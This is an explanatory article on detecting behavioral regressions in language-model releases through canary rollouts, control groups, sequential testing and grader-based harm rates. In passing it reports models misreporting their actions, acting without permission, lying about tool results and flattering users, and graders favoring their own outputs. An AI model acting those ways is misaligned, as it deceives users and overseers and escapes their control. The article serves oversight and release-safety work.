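# Canary Analysis and Sequential Testing for Detecting Behavioral Regressions in Model Releases

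## What a behavioral regression is and how a canary release looks for one

Canary analysis is a method of releasing a new version of software gradually while measuring whether it is worse than the version it replaces. The operator sends a small share of live traffic to the new version, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the two groups over the same period. Engineers use it on ordinary web services to catch errors and slow responses. With a language model, the things it writes or does can get worse even when the servers run normally. Sequential testing is the branch of statistics for analyzing results before all the data are in. A canary release needs it because the operator has to check the results early in order to stop early if the new version is harmful.

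### Behavioral regressions

A behavioral regression is a change for the worse in how a model behaves, compared with the version it replaces. An outage is much easier to detect because requests fail or time out, and the server returns error codes that a monitor can count without reading any conversations. A model with a behavioral regression may still answer every request on time and in fluent text.

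In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less prone to laziness than its predecessor, but it had got worse in two other ways, according to Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. It did not always tell users truthfully which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI caught these regressions before release. An error counter would not have detected them in a released model, because neither behavior registers as an error.

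A behavioral regression is also different from a fall in a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and developers usually judge a release by its average score. That average can rise while particular answers get worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. In one update of the open-weight model Qwen, the answer to a question about the loudest animal on Earth changed from the blue whale to the howler monkey. An update that fixes eight answers in every hundred and breaks five raises the score by three points, but a user who relied on one of those five now gets a wrong answer.

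Negative flips concern right and wrong answers, but much of a model's behavior can't be graded that way. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a manual comparison of versions of Anthropic's model Claude on coding prompts. Some versions added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Aggregate correctness scores alone would not have revealed these changes. *Alteron* (2026) presents a tool that runs the same fixed tests on successive versions of a text classifier. In a pilot, it flagged 16 behavioral regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release under the tool's rules. Both studies are small, and Alteron's count depends on the thresholds its developers chose, so neither gives a usable estimate of how common such changes are.

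Some changes are hard to see in any single conversation. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contrasts this habit with the usual kind of bug, where an evaluation score collapses and points to a specific change. A single goblin is harmless, and the habit became hard to miss only over several generations of models. A harmful habit can develop just as gradually, so the quantity to measure is how often the behavior occurs across many conversations.

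### Where regressions come from

The most obvious source of a behavioral regression is a new set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Users also depend on the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts ahead of every conversation), the default settings, and the software that carries text to and from the model. A fault in any of these can look to users like a worse model.

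Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is a useful case because none of its three causes involved new weights. Over March and April 2026, users of the company's coding product complained that Claude had deteriorated. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Internal tests had found a slight loss of intelligence and a large gain in speed. Users disliked the trade, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7.
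- On March 26 it shipped code to clear old reasoning, once, from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had turned up no regression. A broader set of evaluations, run later, included one that fell by 3%, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

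The three changes reached different slices of traffic on different dates, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. Comparing users with and without each change on the same days is the natural way to separate their effects, and the company has since promised gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce intelligence. The March 26 bug would still have been hard for a canary to detect, because it affected only sessions that someone had left idle and then resumed, and averaging over all sessions would have diluted its effect.

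Serving infrastructure can also cause regressions. Three separate infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's output in August and early September 2025, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). *Test Before You Deploy* also reports a database function that passed every test with one Claude model and failed a safety check the next day, and interprets this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. That is a single observation, and a model that samples its replies at random can fail a second try by chance. Still, it illustrates why the "version" under test has to include everything deployed with the model, such as the prompt and the serving infrastructure. Even a one-line edit to a prompt can deserve the same caution as a new model.

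### A staged release

A new version is called the canary while it serves only a small share of live traffic. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because gas overcame the birds first, and it is unrelated to the "canary strings" that benchmark authors put in their data as markers. Users who get the new version form the canary group, and users who stay on the old version over the same period form the control group.

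A developer first runs whatever tests it can offline, then moves to live traffic. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists evaluation datasets, hands-on checks by experts and safety evaluations, followed by a trial on a small number of users. The GPT-4o update it describes went through these steps and still turned out to flatter users. Developers go on to test with real users because test environments never match production exactly and never cover every situation, as Google's *Canarying Releases* explains.

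The operator then begins the staged release by routing a small share of traffic to the new version and recording results for each version separately. If the canary group does markedly worse, the operator pauses the release and rolls back, returning those users to the old version. If the two groups look alike, the operator increases the share and compares again, until the new version serves everyone.

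Google gives the example of a faulty web service that fails 20% of the requests it receives. Releasing it to 5% of traffic instead of all traffic reduces the overall failure rate from 20% to 1%. This protects users but also makes the fault harder to detect, since a 1% failure rate across the whole service may be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. Measuring each version separately makes the 20% failure rate obvious.

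*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending 5–10% of traffic to the canary and monitoring it for 24–48 hours after a prompt change. This is a sensible rule of thumb for common problems, but a fixed number of hours doesn't account for how rare a harm is. Google advises running a canary long enough to see a representative sample, which takes more traffic when requests are more varied. It also recommends relying on blunt signals such as crashes in the early, small stages and leaving subtler measures for the larger ones. Conversations with a language model are extremely varied and most behavioral harms are subtle, so both pieces of advice favor longer and larger canaries than a web service would need. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that canary deployment is standard practice for software, but that its use for models whose input data keep shifting has had little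 formal treatment.

### Worse than what?

A developer can compare two versions by their harm rates. The harm rate is the share of conversations in which the model does a defined harmful thing, such as claiming to have run a test that it never ran. A grader, which is a classifier or another language model, labels each conversation as harmful or not. The new version's exposure is the number of conversations it has served so far. If the grader labels $x$ conversations as harmful in an exposure of $n$, the observed harm rate is $x/n$. The developer cares about the underlying rate, which would emerge over a very long run, and the observed rate varies around it by chance.

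Canary analysis compares the new version with the old one instead of checking it against an absolute limit on the harm rate. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's automated system as answering the question "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" without trying to establish absolute health. This approach suits language models because nobody knows the "right" rate of most misbehavior. It also protects against errors that affect both versions alike. When they run at the same time, a news event or holiday that changes what people ask will affect both groups, and a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict with both. Comparing this week's new version with last week's old one would lose that protection, because time is among the largest sources of change in any such measurement. Developers also tend to describe new models in relative terms. OpenAI, for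 example, presented GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions.

Comparing a new version only with the old one can miss problems. If the old version is bad, an equally bad new one passes, and a series of releases could each pass while being slightly worse than the last. A fault in shared infrastructure can also degrade both versions at once, so Google recommends keeping some absolute limits alongside the comparison.

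Statisticians frame the comparison as a test of a null hypothesis, the dull possibility that the data have to overturn. Here it is that the new version is no worse than the old:

$$H_0: \; p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}},$$

where the two $p$'s are the underlying harm rates. A developer willing to accept a small worsening can add a tolerance margin to the right-hand side, meaning the largest increase that it has decided in advance to put up with. The test can then go wrong in two ways. It can report a regression when there is none, and the probability of this is the false-alarm rate. Or it can miss a real one. The probability that the test does report a regression of a given size is its power against a regression of that size. False alarms have a price beyond the delayed release, because operators come to ignore or switch off a canary process that is too noisy, as Google warns.

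### A running example

Suppose the old version does some harmful thing in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and the new version does it in 2 of every 10,000. The developer sends 1% of traffic to the new version, the canary, and does not yet know that the rate has doubled.

Rates of this order are realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations with a candidate model in place of the old one and counting undesired behavior, which it discusses in cases per 100,000. OpenAI estimates that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and the harm in the example is much more common than that. But the method's predictions differed from the rates later seen in deployment by a median factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly tenfold. A predicted doubling would therefore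 be little more than a warning, and it would take live traffic to confirm it.

If the service handles a million conversations a day, the canary gets 10,000 of them and produces, on average, two harmful conversations a day where the old version would have produced one. The control group produces about 99 in its 990,000 conversations, so the old version's rate is easier to estimate than the new one's. Across the whole service, the harm rate rises from 1.00 to 1.01 per 10,000, which is too small a change for any overall monitor to detect. A full release would cause 100 additional harmful conversations every day.

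The simplest rule is to check the canary's count after one day and raise an alarm if it reaches a threshold. If we treat the old rate as known and the conversations as independent, we can calculate the probability of an alarm with the Poisson distribution (the standard formula for counts of rare events).

| Alarm if the canary's count is at least | False-alarm rate | Power against a doubling |
|---|---|---|
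| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% |

None of these rows meets the conventional standard of about a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. Reducing both at once requires comparing more conversations, which means running a longer or larger canary. More people then use the new version before anyone knows whether it is worse.

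There are four difficulties. First, the table assumes that somebody has counted the harmful conversations correctly. When only one or two in 10,000 are harmful, a grader that wrongly flags even a tiny share of the rest will produce more false flags than real ones. Second, the table's false-alarm rates hold for a single look after one day, but a team running a live canary will look every day or every hour, and each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. Repeating a one-look test like this is called peeking. Third, the rarer the harm, the more conversations it takes to distinguish a doubling from chance. Fourth, the traffic changes. If the new version draws more users with risky requests, its harm rate can double even though it responds to any given request just as the old version did.

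## Comparing a canary group with a control group

The alarm thresholds above are based on a known harm rate for the old version. In a real release, the operator has to measure both versions at the same time. Companies that release software many times a day have automated this comparison. Google built the Canary Analysis Service (CAS) for its own use and later released an open-source tool, Kayenta, with Netflix. Both were meant for web services, and some of their rules work badly for rare harms.

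### Google's Canary Analysis Service

CAS never changes the running service. A separate rollout tool installs the new version on some machines, then sends CAS a request that specifies a canary population, a control population and the period to compare. Davidovič and Beyer call this combination a trial. One request can contain several trials. For example, a new front end can cause problems in its back end, so engineers may compare the canary and control front ends in one trial and their back ends in another.

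Within each trial, CAS runs a set of checks. Each check applies a statistical function to one metric, such as the crash rate, measured over time in both populations, and returns PASS or FAIL. If any check in any trial fails, the whole evaluation fails, and the rollout tool can roll back or alert a person. CAS deliberately returns no p-value or confidence score, because every rollout tool would need its own rule for acting on one. CAS needs at least five minutes of data and evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

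If one failed check is enough to fail a release, each added check makes a false alarm more likely, so comparisons on many metrics need a correction. CAS reduces false alarms by storing past verdicts and using them to learn what is normal for each service. If a check has failed often enough in similar releases, CAS treats the failure as normal for that service and ignores it.

This creates a weakness, which Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge. An engineer who believes a failure was a mistake will retry the release, and CAS records each retry as another observation. Suppose a check has passed 19 times, and CAS predicts a pass as long as more than 90% of past results were passes. (These numbers are invented, and CAS also gives more weight to recent and similar releases.) If a dangerous release fails twice, the pass rate is still just above 90% (19 of 21), but a third failure lowers it to 86% (19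 of 22). CAS now predicts that the check will fail, so it ignores the failure on the fourth attempt and the release can go ahead. Davidovič and Beyer think the risk shrinks as engineers come to trust the system and investigate failures instead of retrying. For harmful behaviors, it seems safer to turn off the learning, which CAS allows, and set the test and its tolerance margin by hand.

### Kayenta and the Mann-Whitney test

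Kayenta scores a canary from 0 to 100 instead of giving it a strict pass or fail. According to Kaul and Phillips in *Introducing Kayenta*, a high score leads to the canary's promotion, a low score triggers a rollback, and a marginal score can go to a person for approval.

Kayenta is part of Spinnaker, a platform for managing software releases. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the default procedure, which starts by cleaning the data. An error counter may produce no readings when there are no errors, so the operator can tell Kayenta to fill the gaps with zeros. The operator can also have it remove outliers, but this is risky when the harm is rare. In the running example, the canary produces about two harmful conversations a day, so roughly 1,438 of the day's 1,440 minute-by-minute counts are zero. Kayenta's rule would class the other two as outliers and delete them.

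Next, Kayenta compares each metric in the two groups with the Mann-Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the readings. For a more common misbehavior, graders might flag 9, 11, 12 and 14 conversations in four successive hours in the control group, and 13, 15, 16 and 18 in a canary group of the same size. The table shows each canary reading minus each control reading.

| Canary reading | minus 9 | minus 11 | minus 12 | minus 14 |
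|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 15 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The canary reading is higher in 15 of the 16 pairs, and this count is the statistic U. If the versions behaved alike, U would be about 8 on average, and all 70 ways of dividing the eight readings into two groups of four would be equally likely. Only two of them give the canary the higher reading in 15 or more pairs, so the probability of such a result is 2/70, or 2.9%. Including equally extreme results in the other direction raises it to 5.7%.

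Because only the order matters, changing the 18 to 180 would leave U at 15. This keeps a single outlier from distorting the result, but it also means that an hour with a burst of harmful conversations counts no more than an hour that is slightly bad.

Kayenta uses a 2% standard, which is stricter than the usual 5%. It calculates a 98% confidence interval for the typical difference between the groups, estimated as the median of all the differences in the table, which here is 4. It then sets a band around zero that extends a quarter of that estimate each way, from −1 to 1. Kayenta labels the metric High only if the whole interval lies above the band and the increase exceeds any minimum that the operator has set. Otherwise it labels the metric Pass (or Low, if the canary is significantly lower and a fall matters). Four readings per group can never produce a High label, because even complete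 separation has a two-sided probability of 2.9%. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends at least 50 readings per metric.

A Pass therefore doesn't mean the two versions are equally good. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response time rises by 23%, more than the 20% the operator allowed, but the metric still passes because the data are noisy. A rare harm may not appear in either group. Spinnaker suggests starting with a three-hour canary, and in the running example a canary group and an equal-sized control group would each serve about 1,250 conversations in that time. There is a 69% chance that neither group would contain a harmful conversation, even though the new version's rate is double. Kayenta would then compare two identical rows of zeros and label the metric Pass.

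Finally, Kayenta sorts the metrics into groups, scores each group by the percentage of its metrics that passed, and averages the group scores using weights that the operator can set. If there is a single group of 10 metrics and 9 pass, the score is 90, which is marginal under the suggested thresholds of 75 and 95. If the group has 20 metrics and 19 pass, the score is 95 and the canary passes, even if the failed metric measures harm. Spinnaker lets operators put such a metric in its own group or mark it as critical so that a serious failure sets the whole score to 0. The suggested settings also run the judgment once an hour for three hours, which is a form of peeking.

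Some evidence suggests that automated canaries work for ordinary software. Davidovič and Beyer believe that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. According to Google Cloud, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of incidents on its services. These are the operators' own estimates, and Google's team found the effect too hard to measure by experiment.

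### Why the control should be a fresh copy

Spinnaker's guidance is to compare the canary with a new copy of the old version, not with servers that are already running. This control should start at the same time as the canary, run on the same number of servers, and receive the same kind and amount of traffic. A newly started server has an empty cache, so it responds more slowly for a while as it fetches data that a long-running server already holds in memory. If the control consists of long-running servers, this slow start looks like a fault in the new version. Kaul and Phillips suggest three new servers for each version, while the rest of the fleet keeps running unchanged.

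The fresh-copy rule still applies to a language model, but mostly to the choice of conversations, since model weights don't need to warm up. On the first day of a release, every conversation that began on the new version is short and recent, while the old version is still serving threads that people started weeks ago. Long threads may well have a different harm rate, so in both groups the developer should count only conversations that began after the canary started. Both versions should also run on equivalent hardware and serving software, because infrastructure bugs alone can degrade a model's answers.

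The rule about equal size is more debatable. In the running example, a control group as small as the canary would produce only about one harmful conversation a day, too few to estimate the old rate well. Using the other 99% of traffic as the control makes that estimate nearly exact and reduces the standard error of the difference by about 18%. A small fresh control is worth the loss of precision when measuring response times, but a larger control seems better for a harm rate, as long as the developer picks its users at random and applies the same rule about new conversations.

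### Assigning users, conversations or requests

A web service can often send each request to either version, because most requests are self-contained. Even so, Google warns that a canary's response can change what the same client requests next, and that next request may go to the control. This happens constantly in conversations with a language model, because the model processes the whole conversation so far before each reply. If the canary gave dangerous advice and the old version then took over, the old version might repeat the advice or apologize for it, and the canary would have partly caused either response. Some services still assign by request because they can't identify their users, as *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) explains, but this is a poor option for a chatbot.

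Assigning whole conversations avoids the problem within a single thread. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) used this method to compare designs of a coding agent. Each new conversation was randomly assigned a design and kept it if the user returned later, but one person could get different designs in different conversations. That is reasonable when each task stands alone, but it works less well for an assistant with memory, which saves notes from one conversation and reads them in the next. If the canary saves a false note about a user and the old version later relies on it, the control group looks worse than it should and the regression looks smaller.

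Users' experience with one version can also affect how they respond to the next. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) considers tests that give the same users first one version and then the other. In its extreme example, a bug annoys some users so much that they never come back, so they are missing from the second period. Users misled by one version may also trust the other less.

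For these reasons a developer should normally assign each user to one version and keep them on it. *SAGE* (2026) did this in tests of chatbot prompts lasting about 48 hours, and reassigned everyone at random for each new round. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers chat models in production, typically gave the new model and the current one 10% of traffic each. Services usually assign users with a hash, a function that turns a user's ID into a number that looks random. Users whose numbers fall in the lowest 1% get the canary. To expand the canary to 5%, the operator raises the cutoff, so nobody who already has the new version loses it. Li, Jamkhande and colleagues (2022), in *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments*, require each user's assignment to stay consistent. They also require assignments to be independent across experiments, so that the same people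 don't end up in every canary. The developer should then check the group sizes for a sample ratio mismatch.

Sometimes the developer has to assign a whole business account to one version instead of assigning each user separately. Colleagues on the account may share files, instructions or an assistant's memory, and their company may insist that all its staff get the same product.

Larger units make contamination less likely but estimates less precise. Offer-Westort and Dimmery (2021), in *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference*, measured both effects while Facebook was tuning its video player. One experiment gave each user a single setting for all videos, and another chose a setting separately for each video. Videos on the same screen compete for bandwidth, so a setting that used a lot of data looked better than it was when neighboring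 videos used less. Assigning by video exaggerated the effects by a factor of about one and a half. Assigning by user avoided this bias but roughly tripled the standard errors. For small adjustments to a video player, they accept some bias in early screening and then confirm the winner in an experiment that assigns by user. Bias is harder to accept in a harm comparison, since more data would narrow the uncertainty without removing the bias.

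The developer can also draw a new random set of users every day. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) shows that this is more precise than following the same users, at least when the analysis does not adjust for their earlier behavior. But people would keep switching between versions, and the developer couldn't see effects that build up as users get to know the new one.

### When many conversations come from one user

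Ten harmful conversations from ten people are stronger evidence of a regression than ten from one person who makes the same risky request every day. Most simple tests treat the two cases alike. The standard correction is the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of conversations per user and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar one user's conversations are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than conversations from different people, and 1 if they all turn out the same way. As *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) explains for repeated runs of the same tasks, dividing the number of observations by $D$ gives the number of independent observations that would be about as informative.

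Correlation between answers to the same prompt can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, so the design effect was $1 + 19 \times 0.258 = 5.9$, and the effective sample size was only about 407.

For a rare harm, $\rho$ is roughly the probability that another conversation from the same user is harmful, given that one was. Suppose this probability is 10%, and that a week of the canary in the running example brings 70,000 conversations from 7,000 users, ten from each. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, so the week provides about as much evidence as 37,000 independent conversations. By the usual large-sample approximation, a test that ignored this correlation and aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate would have an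 actual rate of about 12%.

The formula assumes that everyone uses the product equally. When some people use it far more than others, statisticians replace $m$ with $(1+c^2)m$, where $m$ is now the average usage and $c$ is the standard deviation of usage divided by that average. In the Facebook experiments, sessions averaged 9.25 videos, but the number varied widely, and the correlation was 0.1. The design effect is 1.8 under the simple formula and 4.9 under the version for uneven use. A few very heavy users of a chatbot could weaken the evidence from a canary in the same way.

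Messages within one conversation are related too. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, analyzed 202 conversations between people and language models and found 81 statistically significant associations when treating every turn as independent. Only 47 remained after a correction for dependence. The data came from just five users, so the exact proportion means little, but the drop is a good reason to count conversations or users instead of turns.

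The simplest solution is to calculate one figure per user and compare those, as *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) did for most of its metrics. An analyst who wants to keep every conversation can use clustered standard errors, which widen the uncertainty to match the dependence measured in the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for benchmark questions that come in related groups. With few users, they may not be enough. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated texts written by the same people and found that accurate intervals also needed an adjustment to the degrees of freedom.

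This correction applies when each user sees only one version. If both versions answer the same prompts, a difficult prompt affects both equally, so its effect cancels out of the comparison. *Who Gets Named* made this exception when comparing models. Assigning versions by conversation has some of the same advantage, because one person's habits can show up in both groups.

### Volunteers and shadow runs

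Many companies give a new version first to people who have asked for early access. At Microsoft, releases pass through "rings", starting with employees, then volunteers outside the company, then all users. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) found that comparing a ring before and after a release could reliably detect only changes of about 10% or more. Randomly assigning people within each ring to the old or new version often made changes of less than 1% detectable.

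One of their cases shows that volunteers' opinions can be misleading. Microsoft tried a new default view in the Android version of Word, and most of the volunteers who gave feedback said they liked it. The experiment showed that engagement rose among people who created or edited documents, about 30% of users, but fell among those who only read them, and the team then redesigned the feature.

Random assignment within a ring makes the comparison fair for the people in that ring, but it doesn't make them typical of all users. Volunteers for a new AI model are likely to include many developers and enthusiasts. If the model has become worse at responding to people in distress, or in a language that few volunteers speak, the problem could go unnoticed until the general release. A canary group drawn at random from all users would include these people in proportion to their share of users, though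 perhaps in very small numbers.

In a shadow run, the operator copies live requests to the new version and records its answers, then discards them, while users see only the old version's replies. Google calls this traffic teeing. Because no users are put at risk, the size of the run depends on the computing budget. In the running example, copying 10% of the traffic would produce 100,000 conversations a day, with about 20 harmful ones from the new version and 10 from the old, provided that the harm appears in a single reply. Both versions also answer the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise.

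A shadow run is weaker from the second message on, because the user is replying to the old version's answer and the new version has to continue a conversation it would have handled differently. Replaying stored prompts has the same limit. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) proves that a test on shared prompts and an experiment with live users can give different results even with unlimited data, because people change what they ask in response to the answers. Someone who receives an excellent draft of a routine email may come back with a much harder request. A shadow run would also miss a habit, such as flattery, that encourages a user's false belief over many turns.

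Agents, models that act through other software, are even harder to test this way. Google points out that artificial traffic sent to a billing system could charge real credit cards, and a shadow agent with working tools could send real emails or delete real files. The operator has to block or simulate those actions, and then can't see how the agent would have reacted to their real results. Shadow runs are therefore most useful before a canary, for catching harms that are obvious in a single answer.

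## Turning conversations into a harm rate

Harmful answers produce no error codes, so evaluators have to estimate each group's harm rate from its conversations. The five steps are to define the harmful behavior, sample conversations, grade them, check some of the grades by hand, and divide the number of harmful conversations by the number graded.

### How OpenAI counts misbehavior

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe this process for the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They defined 20 categories, such as "lying about tools", which means inventing or misstating what a tool returned. They then sampled ChatGPT conversations (about 700,000 for GPT-5.4) and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the last reply in each. Flagged cases of lying about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, while needless requests for confirmation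 fell from 45 to 18. They kept each grader's instructions fixed across versions because editing them could itself have changed the measured rate.

These are rates per reply, whereas a rate per conversation also depends on how many replies each conversation contains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that graders would flag about 0.056% of that model's replies as possible harassment. If flags were independent, a conversation with ten replies would have about a 0.56% chance of containing at least one. A new version that encourages longer conversations could therefore have a higher rate per conversation even if its replies were no worse. Grading single replies also works badly for habits that become harmful only over many turns.

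### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI skipped the first step when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

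The offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, a randomized comparison with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. It went with the positive evaluation and A/B test results despite the testers' unease.

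- On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished the next day.
- Over the weekend it monitored early use and feedback. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage.
- On Monday, April 28, it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

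A test can't detect a behavior that none of its metrics measure. The A/B test compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a flattering model may well do better on all three. A larger test would have measured user approval more precisely, which would have made the launch look safer. The testers' vague discomfort was better evidence because it didn't require anyone to define the problem first. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its deployment evaluations and has committed to blocking launches over bad behavior even when A/B results look good.

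A metric also has to affect the release decision. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 generated test conversations, the automatic release check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader did write 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, but its form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalization), and it filed 113 of the notes under brand voice. The release check didn't use the grader's scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent hung or broke a hard-coded rule. This is one company's product, but other teams could easily make the same mistake.

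### When most flags are false

Even with the right metric, graders make mistakes. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag. Suppose a grader has 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and 1 in every 10,000 of the old version's conversations is harmful, as in the running example. The table shows the results for a million conversations.

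| | Harmful conversations | Correct flags | False flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 1,095 |
| New version, harm doubled | 200 | 190 | 1,000 | 1,190 |
| New version, same harm, specificity 99.89% | 100 | 95 | 1,100 | 1,195 |

With the old version, only about 9% of the flags are real. When the harm doubles, the number of flags rises by only about 9%, because the false flags stay where they were. (A rise this small takes far more traffic to detect.)

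Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a grader, because one that never flags anything would be right 99.99% of the time. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The grader that never flags anything has a J of 0, and the one in the table has 0.949. J measures how much of a true difference between two models' harm rates shows up in their flagged rates, but it doesn't account for the noise from false flags, which matters a great deal when harm is rare. A grader with only 80% sensitivity but 99.99% specificity has a lower J, about 0.80, but it would produce 180 flags per million conversations with the old version and 260 if the harm rate doubled, a rise of 44%. For rare harms, it seems worth giving up some sensitivity to get higher specificity.

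Specificity this high is achievable, at least for some categories. Williams and colleagues' graders flagged extremism in 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. Even if all of those flags were false, their specificity on that traffic was at least 99.995%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the developer knows a grader's error rates, it can work backward from the flagged rate to the harm rate. Let $f$ be the flagged rate, $p$ the true harm rate, and $Se$ and $Sp$ the sensitivity and specificity. Flags come from harmful conversations that the grader catches and harmless ones that it gets wrong:

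$$f = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

For the old version, $f$ is 0.0010949, so the estimate is 0.0000949 / 0.949, or 1 in 10,000, as it should be. If a grader never flags anything, the denominator is zero and the estimate can't be corrected. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with their release check.

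The developer has to estimate both error rates from hand-labeled conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates and a method for dividing the labeling effort between harmful and harmless conversations. In the paper's formula, uncertainty about sensitivity is multiplied by the harm rate, so when harm is rare, almost all the uncertainty from these estimates comes from specificity. Even with 10,000 hand-labeled harmless conversations, the corrected harm rate would have a standard error of about 3.3 per 10,000, more than three times the rate itself, so the estimate could easily be negative.

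### When the grader treats two versions differently

If the grader made the same mistakes with both versions, false flags would add noise to the comparison but not bias it. In the last row of the table, the new version is exactly as harmful as the old one, but its style causes slightly more false flags, lowering specificity from 99.9% to 99.89%. The number of flags rises by 9%, about as much as if the harm had doubled. A Rogan-Gladen correction that still used the old specificity would give an estimate of 2.05 harmful conversations per 10,000. If specificity instead rose to 99.91%, it would hide a real doubling of harm, because the total would stay at about 1,090 flags.

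Changes in style can affect graders much more than this. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers in different styles without changing their content. Human annotators gave almost exactly the same labels as before. But when the answers read like stories, the HarmBench grader missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and LLaMA Guard wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones, up from 12%. The test had only 50 harmless answers, so the second increase is three answers, and both graders are older and fairly small. Still, a rise of 6 percentage points is 600 times the slip in the table.

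Graders also tend to favor their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, a grader could be over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if it had written the answer. Using several graders together reduced the bias but didn't remove it. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders also gave higher scores to other models in their own families, although a small Llama model gave its own answers lower scores. If a developer grades a canary with its own old model, the scores might therefore favor the old version, and grading with the new model could favor the new one.

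OpenAI has questioned some of the grades in tests of its own releases. In a set of difficult test prompts about hate speech, the share of acceptable answers fell from 94.3% with GPT-5.4 to 86.8% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, a use its policies allow. It also measured an increase in fabricated facts, but suspected that the software that removes personal details from conversations was causing false positives and might be affecting the two versions differently.

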